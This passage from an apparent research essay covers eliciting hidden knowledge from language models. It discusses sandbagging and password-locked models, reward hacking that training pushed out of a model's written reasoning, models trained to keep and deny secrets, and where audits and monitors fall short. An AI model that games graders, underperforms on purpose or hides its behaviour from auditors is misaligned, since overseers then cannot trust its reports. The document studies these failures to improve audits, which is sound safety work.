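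A small effect is also ambiguous, because the model may behave much the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the edit may have left another representation of the test in place. A new probe on the later layers would help distinguish these possibilities. Without such checks, good behaviour in a recognised test remains weak evidence of alignment. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence for or against its alignment because the model recognised evaluations so often.

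More specific claims are easier to test. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that summarised Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, the model showed hidden awareness of grading in about 24 percent of training episodes in certain coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high. The model almost never wrote this awareness down, and it affected how the model presented its work, such as by hedging, but not the code itself. If that is right, suppressing its representation of grading should reduce the hedging without changing the quality of the code.

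## Getting the model to say it

If a new prompt or further training gets a model to state a fact, it is no longer true that the model never states it. But the prompt or training may have supplied the fact, so the result doesn't show that the model already knew it.

The problem of telling whether questions reveal knowledge or supply it is much older than AI. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a boy who has never studied geometry until the boy can say how to draw a square with twice the area of another. Socrates concludes that the boy had the knowledge all along. A sceptic would say that Socrates's leading questions gave it to him. With language models, researchers can at least estimate how much of the answer they supplied themselves.

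### How much each method puts in

Rewording a question usually adds very little information, unless the new wording hints at the answer. But researchers who try many prompts and keep the best one add information by choosing it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for the similar case of choosing among trained models. Choosing one of N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the right answers, so choosing one of eight conveys at most three bits.

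Choosing one of eight prompts by checking their answers adds at most three bits of information. That is too little to supply the answers to 1,200 logic problems, but enough to supply the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Someone who tries eight prompts on one such question and reports the prompt that produced the right answer has shown almost nothing about whether the model knew the answer.

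Worked examples show the model the task, the format and some answers. The logic experiment gave only four examples, each with a YES-or-NO label. Even four labels could teach a simple rule, such as answering NO when the conclusion contains "not". The better evidence against teaching is that the examples mostly moved the cut-off.

Asking a model to reason for longer doesn't supply the answer, but it does give the model more computation. Someone who works out on paper that 47 × 68 is 3,196 didn't necessarily know this beforehand. An answer that appears only after reasoning is therefore good evidence that the model can work it out, but weak evidence that it already had the answer. However, an arbitrary fact, such as who made the B58 bus, can't be derived from nothing, so if reasoning reliably produces such facts, the model must have stored them or enough clues to infer them.

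Further training can add the most new information to the model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, can supply every fact that the researcher later tests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. If a model is right 2.5 percent of the time, a grade carries about 0.17 bits on average. Over thousands of answers, the model can still learn a good deal from these grades.

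### Telling drawing out from teaching

One test is how few training examples a model needs before it shows what it knows. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model that has an ability but doesn't show it can start with the same score as one that lacks it. To tell the two apart, they measure how much a model absorbs from its training data. They use the kind of coding Voita and Titov applied to probes, but on the language model itself.

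The cost of a label, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. The researcher records this cost for each example just before the model trains on it, and compares it with the trained model's average cost on new examples:

excess description length = Σ (cost of label *i* before training on it − final average cost on new examples)

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both end at 0.2 bits. If one reaches its final level after 10 examples, its excess is 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits. If the other needs 800, its excess is 640 bits. Both score the same before and after training, but the first is much more likely to have already had most of the ability. If the labels are random, the excess is close to zero however well a model memorises them, because memorising them doesn't help it predict new ones.

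A small excess doesn't prove that the ability was there. Eight bits are enough to pick one rule out of 256, so the model may have learned a simple rule that it had never applied to this task. Donoway and colleagues also show that learning the format of the answers can produce a quick early improvement unrelated to acquiring the ability.

How quickly a model learns a fact can also be evidence that it already partly knew it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained models to match medical terms with their identifiers in a standard catalogue. The models learned pairs faster when they already partly encoded them than when the pairs were essentially absent from their original training data. Speed is therefore useful evidence across many facts but a poor guide to any single one, because a model can learn a new fact, such as who makes a bus, from one example.

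Another test is whether the gains extend to facts that were not in the training data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a design that can be adapted for this. It divides facts into those a model knows well and those it doesn't know, trains on some of both, and holds back other well-known facts for testing. The facts are unrelated, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book, so learning one should not help with another. Better answers then reflect learning the format if the facts were already known, and learning the facts themselves if they were not.

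To test elicitation, a researcher would also hold back from training some facts that the model seems not to know. If training on other facts makes the model answer correctly about the held-back ones, the training didn't supply those answers, although it may have taught the model to guess better. A control with the same answer format and the same most common answers would help rule out guessing.

Such gains are possible because storing a fact and retrieving it are partly separate. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which a small amount of training on one form of request improved retrieval of facts the models had never seen in that form. The models had learned the facts but still needed to learn how to answer that kind of request. This result may not hold for facts learned from natural text.

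A third test gives the same treatment to a model known to lack the fact. If that model improves just as much, the method is probably teaching the fact. Such a model is hard to find. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) asked six models 1,000 questions from each of two datasets before any fine-tuning, and treated accuracies of 3.8 to 6.0 percent as evidence that the facts were new to them. But Donoway's point applies here too, since a model can also score low because it doesn't express facts it knows. It is safer to invent the facts and train only one of two copies of a model on them.

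### Rewarding a model by coin toss

In the most unusual test, which Mao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and a coin toss decides which ones get a reward. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Since correct and incorrect answers have the same chance of a reward, the rewards can't teach the model which are correct.

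Mao and colleagues applied this to versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in training. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems, kept 200 for testing, and trained each version for 500 steps, either with random rewards or with rewards for correct answers.

After 34 billion tokens of training, random rewards raised the model's average accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, and correct rewards by only 0.4. At the end of the main training stage, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, accuracy was 2.5 percent before any rewards. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3.

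The next stage used a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of texts. After only 5 billion tokens of this stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting level of 13.5 percent. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, so the other four must have ended, on average, close to where they began.

At any one moment, the random pushes average out to zero, but they don't cancel exactly within a run. How they can change the model depends on the answers it already tends to write. In some runs, they evidently reinforced a useful way of answering.

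One explanation is that a better model writes more good answers for the coin toss to reward. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained the versions from just before and just after the change of stage on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, whichever version had written the answers. It gained 4.5 points to the earlier version's 0.6 on one set of answers, and 13.7 to 2.9 on the other. So the difference must come partly from the model being trained.

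Another experiment replaced the arithmetic problems in the training prompts with meaningless random tokens. When the prompts still included the instruction to solve a math problem, training with random rewards raised one version's accuracy from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy did not rise above 23 percent in any of the 32 runs. The successful runs provided no right answers or real problems to learn from, so the skill must have come largely from earlier training.

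That fits what is known about the second stage, whose texts included school math problems much like the test questions. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the model already had a complete method for solving them. The training may only have taught the model to produce its answers more reliably. For example, replies were limited to 96 tokens, so learning to reach the answer sooner could have raised the score.

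The method is also unreliable. Across twelve versions from the second stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points in only three. A large gain is good evidence that the reward didn't teach the answers, but the lack of one is weak evidence either way. The method would probably work poorly for obscure facts, because random rewards can only reinforce answers that the model produces. In Gekhman's most striking cases, the answer never appeared in 1,000 samples.

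### When nothing comes out

A failed attempt at elicitation shows only that the methods tried didn't work with the effort spent. How strongly it suggests the model lacks the knowledge depends on how often the same methods succeed when the knowledge is there.

Researchers can test ways of getting a model to reveal what it knows by using password-locked models, which they train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Because they know the ability is present, they can check whether a method recovers it without the password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow subject area. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

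The Elicitation Game, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several elicitation methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind designed to resist them. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only further training recovered it from the more resistant models. An auditor using only prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models couldn't do the tasks.

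Although steering had failed earlier, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a different form of it works as well as further training at eliciting hidden capabilities from password-locked models. A method's failure may therefore reflect how researchers applied it as well as what the model contains.

These differences can be large enough to change a conclusion. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. One method recovers the ability from 90 percent of models that have it, and another from 30 percent. Each gives a false positive in 5 percent of models that lack it. If the better method finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50 to about 10 percent, compared with 42 percent if the weaker one finds nothing.

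Success rates from password-locked models may also be too optimistic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that abilities may be easier to draw out of these models than out of models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. The form of the test also matters, even when a model has no motive to underperform. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models learn to recognise facts and to recall them at different points in training, so a model that fails to name an answer might still pick it from a list.

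### The honest reporter and the evaluation simulator

One way to find out what a model knows is to train it to tell the truth and then ask it. But training on correct answers can teach the model those answers, so a right answer to a question from the training data is weak evidence of what the model believed before. A deeper problem is that some questions have answers nobody can check.

Friedl and colleagues analyse this with definitions of truthfulness and honesty that depend on different things. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the thing asked about. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the system considers most probable, given what it observes. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

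P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations)

where the probabilities are the system's own. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful. So can a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and ignores a report that was correct.

The definition requires only a best guess. A system that assigns a probability of 40 percent to sunshine, 35 percent to rain and 25 percent to fog answers honestly when it outputs "sunshine", even though it assigns a 60 percent probability to other weather.

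Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. They assume the system is right about what it directly observes, and that its beliefs concern the same variables as the real environment. They call a system "robustly capable" if it always finds the strategy that earns the highest training score, even when conditions change. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information to work out the answer will be truthful exactly when it is honest. Rewarding true answers should then encourage honesty, if the graders can tell which answers are true.

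Their two main results concern graders who can't always do so. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather using reports that measure temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine. Suppose they infer it from temperature and mark "sunny" as correct on every hot day. A system that works out from the other measurements that a hot day is overcast will lose marks for saying so.

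According to the first theorem, if the graders' mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, every robustly capable system will become an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answers its graders would believe because training rewards those answers. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a system that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

The second theorem covers graders who make no mistakes during training. Suppose a system learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer labels every training example correctly. The system can get a perfect score by predicting either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. The two strategies give different answers only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favor one system over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce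 either one.

When such a system says that a new piece of code is correct, it may believe this, or it may have found a bug and predicted that the engineer would miss it. Additional correct labels of the same kind can't show which of these happened. The answer is evidence of what the system believes only if there is another reason to think it reports its beliefs honestly.

Economists have found ways to reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. This works because each bid has consequences for the bidder. But Friedl and colleagues want a system that also answers honestly in ordinary conversations, where no reward depends on the answer.

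Their results are narrower than the title *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests. The second theorem shows that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but gives no probability. Real training methods favor some solutions because they are easier to learn, and the theorem doesn't establish whether honesty is one of these. The first theorem applies to systems that respond optimally to every change in their environment, which no current language model does. Neither theorem rules out methods that also use a system's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest trying. Such methods would still have to work on questions that people can't check, as in the vault case.

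Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers share one set of variables, which is a serious limitation. A weather model might predict rain very well by tracking pressure and moisture without representing anything that corresponds to "fog". They ask what an honest answer about fog would be for such a model, but set the problem aside, along with questions about causes. A solution within their framework could therefore still fail for a system that divides up the world differently.

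### Teaching a model not to say it

Training can also make a model stop mentioning something it still does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If those features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

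This small run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Anyone judging the first run by the model's own words would have thought the training was working.

A model's silence may therefore come from its training, which is a reason to put the same questions to an earlier version. If the earlier version mentions its shortcuts and the later one takes them without comment, the later one has probably learned not to mention them, though it may instead no longer recognize them as shortcuts. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, so hidden states may help distinguish these cases. But such a signal could reflect the kind of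 task that invites shortcuts, so a probe for it would need the same controls as any other.

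## Trying the methods on models with known secrets

A method's finding that a model is hiding something is weak evidence until researchers know how often the method is wrong. They can't check this on an ordinary model, because what the model knows is in dispute. They therefore use model organisms, which are models with a secret planted in them. They give these models to investigators who don't know the secrets, and count how often the investigators find them. The investigators should also examine models with no planted secret, to see how often the method finds secrets that aren't there. Most studies have tested whether investigators find planted secrets much more thoroughly than they have tested for these false positives.

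### Right answers for Alice, wrong ones for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early set of such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on twelve kinds of two-choice question. The training examples gave correct answers when the prompt contained the name Alice, and answers with a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 25 + 41 = 76 true and 25 + 41 = 66 false.

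The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts. On those prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so testing the probe there shows which one it learned.

The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between two AUC scores. Every probe was scored against the true answers. The lower score came from a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers, so a probe that recovered none of the gap would track the truth no better than Bob's answers do. The higher score came from a probe trained on Alice's prompts to predict the right answers. Recovering the whole gap would mean doing as well on Bob's prompts as a probe can do on Alice's.

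People can usually label only the easier questions, so Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The gap then ran from 0.53 to 0.87 on average, and the best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap. It recovered 92 percent for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40 percent for school science. CCS, the method that needs no labels, recovered 54 percent when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15 percent when trained on everything, so being able to use unlabelled examples didn't help it. Probes on the later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, so the choice of layer also mattered.

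These results are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But every model had also learned to answer the same kinds of question correctly for Alice, which probably helped it represent the right answers clearly. A model that makes the same mistake in every context might not represent them as clearly.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector to flag prompts on which the model's answers should not be trusted. It measured how far the probe outputs on a new prompt were from those typical of Alice's easy questions. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. However, the various versions still scored 0.69 to 0.90 on the three sets of questions where the models did not behave very differently for the two names. They were probably responding partly to the name, or to something else that came with it.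 Adding a third name for which the model always answers correctly would have tested this.

### A word, an instruction and a gender

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep three kinds of secret. The first model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. They trained it on 300 conversations that were full of hints but never included the word, so the model had to infer it.

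The second model receives an ordinary question together with an instruction written in Base64, a standard code for representing data as letters and digits. The instruction might be to reply in Polish or to write like a telegram. The model obeys but won't reveal the instruction.

The third is the model from the opening section that denies knowing the user's gender. When asked how much iron the user needs, for example, the version for a female user recommends 18 milligrams a day for most women aged 19 to 50, and the version for a male user recommends 8. The training data for all three models included examples of refusing to reveal the secret.

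Before testing any detection method, the researchers checked that each model had learned its secret and used it. They asked the first model to think of any word and give a hint, and a second language model judged whether the hint fitted the secret word. They gave the second trained model encoded instructions that were not in its training data. For the third they wrote 400 two-choice questions whose right answers depend on the user's gender. Each trained model did far better than the original model, and about as well as the original did with the secret in its prompt. Both comparisons are worth copying, because the first shows that the model acts on the information and the second estimates how well it could do if it used the information fully.

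The investigator was a small language model, which the researchers called the auditor. They told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. A judge scored the best of the five from 0 to 100 for how close it was in meaning to the actual instruction. The researchers chose a model that can't read Base64 so that the auditor couldn't just decode the instruction.

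The table shows the auditor's scores on prompts that were direct demands for the secret. The logit lens converts a hidden state from a middle layer into tokens as if it came from the last layer. A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into features, which researchers label with short descriptions.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
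| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Also tokens from the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Also tokens most similar to the hidden state | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Also feature descriptions from a sparse autoencoder | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Also a reply whose opening words the auditor's side wrote | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Also text the model wrote in the user's role | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The last two methods need only the model's text, and they did best for all three secrets. One makes the model continue a reply that has already begun to reveal the secret. The other has the model write the user's side of the conversation, because it may have learned to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant.

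No method worked well for the secret word, perhaps because a model can refuse to reveal a word without representing it internally. Training had also strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for the word in another language raised the success rate.

The internal methods found the secret word much more often when the prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, since the model then had to use the word. With the best method, the auditor's score rose from 42.1 to 85.1. For the other two secrets, the best internal scores were slightly lower than when the prompts demanded the secret, but still well above those from the prompt and reply alone (48.8 against 23.7 for the instruction, and 85.4 against 51.8 for gender). As a control, the researchers took the same kind of information from the original model, which has no secret, and the scores were 29.9 for the word, 27.4 for the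 instruction and 50.0 for gender. The improvement therefore came from the trained model's hidden states rather than from the auditor's skill at guessing from any list of words.

### When the model's own words can be trusted

Text-only methods may do well on planted secrets because the models happen to answer truthfully once a method gets past their refusals. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 small models. Each made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. Some models had learned to explain the rule truthfully, some had learned to give a false explanation, and some had learned no explanation.

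An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The last column is for relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the prompt affected the output. It was the most accurate of the internal tools.

| Explanations the model learned | Decisions only | With the model's explanation | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
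| True | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| None | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| False | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 |

Using the model's explanations worked best when they were true, but was slightly worse than ignoring them when they were false. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders made almost no difference in any of the three cases. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being tested, and hardly at all on whether the rule used that fact. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could see that the scores barely distinguished information the model used from information it only contained.

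Another 2026 successor, *AuditBench*, gives the auditor much less help. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, has to find a hidden behaviour, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, without any hint of what it is. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and raised the figure to 58.0 percent. No internal tool did as well. Sometimes the agent missed the significance of evidence that a tool had produced. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

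Attempts to plant a behaviour can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the models from this collection against two criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, so if an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

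### Traces of the training

Planting a secret by narrow finetuning may make it unusually easy to read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on ordinary web text before and after this finetuning and averaged the change in their hidden states over the first few tokens. They then added a multiple of this average to the finetuned model's hidden states while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked a model trained to love cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "a cozy cat coffee".

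An agent with access to these differences identified the broad subject of the training for 91 percent of 33 models. The best agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39 percent. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces, so success on narrowly trained models may not carry over to commercial ones.

Comparing a model's outputs before and after training can reveal similar traces. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the tokens that gained most in a model hiding the word "smile" included "selfies" and "photographs". The method in both studies requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

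The most obvious remedy is to mix the secret with unrelated training data, so that the examples no longer share a single theme. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten about the subject greatly weakened the traces, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related material. In an earlier version, they had trained the word and gender models without this chat, and the internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The secrets and methods were the same in both versions, so the training mix alone can make a method look better than it is.

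But mixing in unrelated data is not a reliable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines in any discussion of military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. When they mixed in unrelated data, activation oracles (the language models that answer questions about hidden states) found the habit less often in two of eight comparisons, more often in two, and about as often in four.

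The researchers also passed on the habits by training fresh models on the outputs of the first ones. The oracles identified the habit 41.1 percent of the time in the first models and 16.3 percent of the time in the second, although both sets of models showed the habits about equally often. A method's success rate therefore depends on how the secret got into the model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models trained in many ways, with the behaviour equally strong in each.

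Planted secrets also tend to be simple. A gender is a choice between two answers, and a secret word can appear directly in a list of tokens. The knowledge that matters in a safety audit, such as a plan that depends on many circumstances, may not correspond to any one word. The auditor also usually knows what to look for. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which tests newer tools on 20 secret-word models, asks an activation oracle "What is the secret word?" Someone examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't know to ask that. *AuditBench* removes this advantage, which may be one reason for its much lower success rates.

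### Censored models

Some of the same researchers have since studied models that nobody trained for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models that often refuse or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have at least some of the facts. The researchers selected 90 questions from 960 generated by GPT-5.2. To check the answers, they collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model.

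Some text-only methods still worked well. The model gave more facts when researchers began its reply for it, had it continue plain text outside the usual chat format, or showed it earlier questions with truthful answers. The last two methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

Sampling text in the user's role had been the best method for all three planted secrets, but it made these two models' answers less honest than using no method. One model usually stopped after a few words, while the other went on to produce another censored answer. The researchers also found no evidence that sparse autoencoders help, although these had raised the auditor's accuracy on gender to 87 percent.

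Further training also worked. Ten ordinary answers per question from the smaller of the two main models revealed 26 percent of the facts. After the model was trained on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, the figure rose to 73 percent. The examples contained none of the facts, so the training drew out what the model had already learned.

This is the best available comparison between planted and unplanted secrets, and it suggests that researchers should not rely on the ranking of methods from one set of models. However, developers deliberately trained these models to avoid certain subjects, and a model that came to conceal something without anyone intending it might respond differently. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. They expect that questions the models always refuse would have favoured a different method, which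 removes the direction for refusal from the model.

### From a positive result to a degree of belief

Take the illustrative figures from the opening section. One model in ten has a secret, so the odds are 1 to 9. The test has a hit rate of 80 percent (the share of models with a secret that it flags) and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent (the share of the others that it flags). By Bayes' rule,

odds after a positive result = prior odds × hit rate / false-alarm rate = 1/9 × 0.8/0.2 = 4/9

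Odds of 4 to 9 equal a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent. The positive result has multiplied the odds by four, but the model still probably has no secret. The prior of 10 percent has to come from outside the test, such as from experience with similar models or, to a limited extent, from parsimony.

This calculation requires the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate. If the false-alarm rate were 2 percent, the same positive result would raise the probability to 82 percent. If it were 60 percent, the probability would rise only to 13 percent. When a study reports only the hit rate, readers therefore can't tell whether a positive result is strong evidence or nearly worthless.

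Most of the studies here do not report a false-alarm rate for models without a secret. Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor that a secret existed, so it would have named a word or a gender for any model. Their control with the original model shows that the internal information matters, but it doesn't measure how often the auditor would report a secret in a model without one. *AuditBench* counts an audit as a success if any of ten predictions is right, so nine wrong predictions don't lower the auditor's score. That is a serious omission, because when the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

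Casademunt and colleagues report false alarms for single answers. They asked each model whether it had just made inaccurate or biased statements. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so a confession should have slightly raised an investigator's confidence in the answer. Asking the model to judge the same answer as if another model had written it worked much better.

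*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes the most direct test of false alarms for whole models. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The other three were harmless, though some had distracting habits such as using too many double negatives. A second team, not knowing which models were underperforming, spent up to 160 person-hours examining them. It flagged all three harmless models and only one of the two underperformers. When it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

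The researchers acknowledge that five models are far too few to estimate a rate. For a positive result to raise the probability that a model has a secret from 10 percent to 90 percent, a test with an 80 percent hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1 percent, researchers would have to test about 300 models without a secret and get no false alarms. Some of those models should have harmless habits, because an unmodified model is too unlikely to set off a false alarm.

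### A second test

If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, another positive result multiplies the odds by four again. They go from 4/9 to 16/9, a probability of 64 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Two probes trained on the same examples can learn the same shortcut, and two methods that read the same layer can react to the same harmless habit. Suppose that the second test also flags 60 percent of the innocent models that the first one flagged, and 90 percent of the guilty ones. Taken alone, it could still have a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. But after a positive result on the first test, a positive result on the second multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5:

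4/9 × 1.5 = 6/9

The probability is then 40 percent, not 64. A weaker second test that fails for different reasons can be more useful than a good one that makes the same mistakes as the first. Mallen and colleagues make a similar point about probes, which can help even if they are no more accurate than other sources of information, as long as their errors differ. Researchers have to run both tests on the same models, including the innocent ones, to find out how much the errors overlap.

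### When the test finds nothing

A negative result multiplies the prior odds by the share of guilty models the test misses, divided by the share of innocent ones it clears. With the same illustrative figures,

odds after a negative result = 1/9 × 0.2/0.8 = 1/36

which is a probability of about 2.7 percent. That is reassuring if the hit rate really is 80 percent for the kind of secret in question. If the test catches only 25 percent of such secrets, the odds become 1/9 × 0.75/0.8, and the probability falls only from 10 percent to 9.4.

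The second case may better describe a model that keeps its secret well. The hardest models in *AuditBench* learned their behaviour from demonstrations and then received the stronger form of training against confessing. Even with ten guesses per audit, the agent found the behaviour in only 22.2 percent of audits across all the tools.
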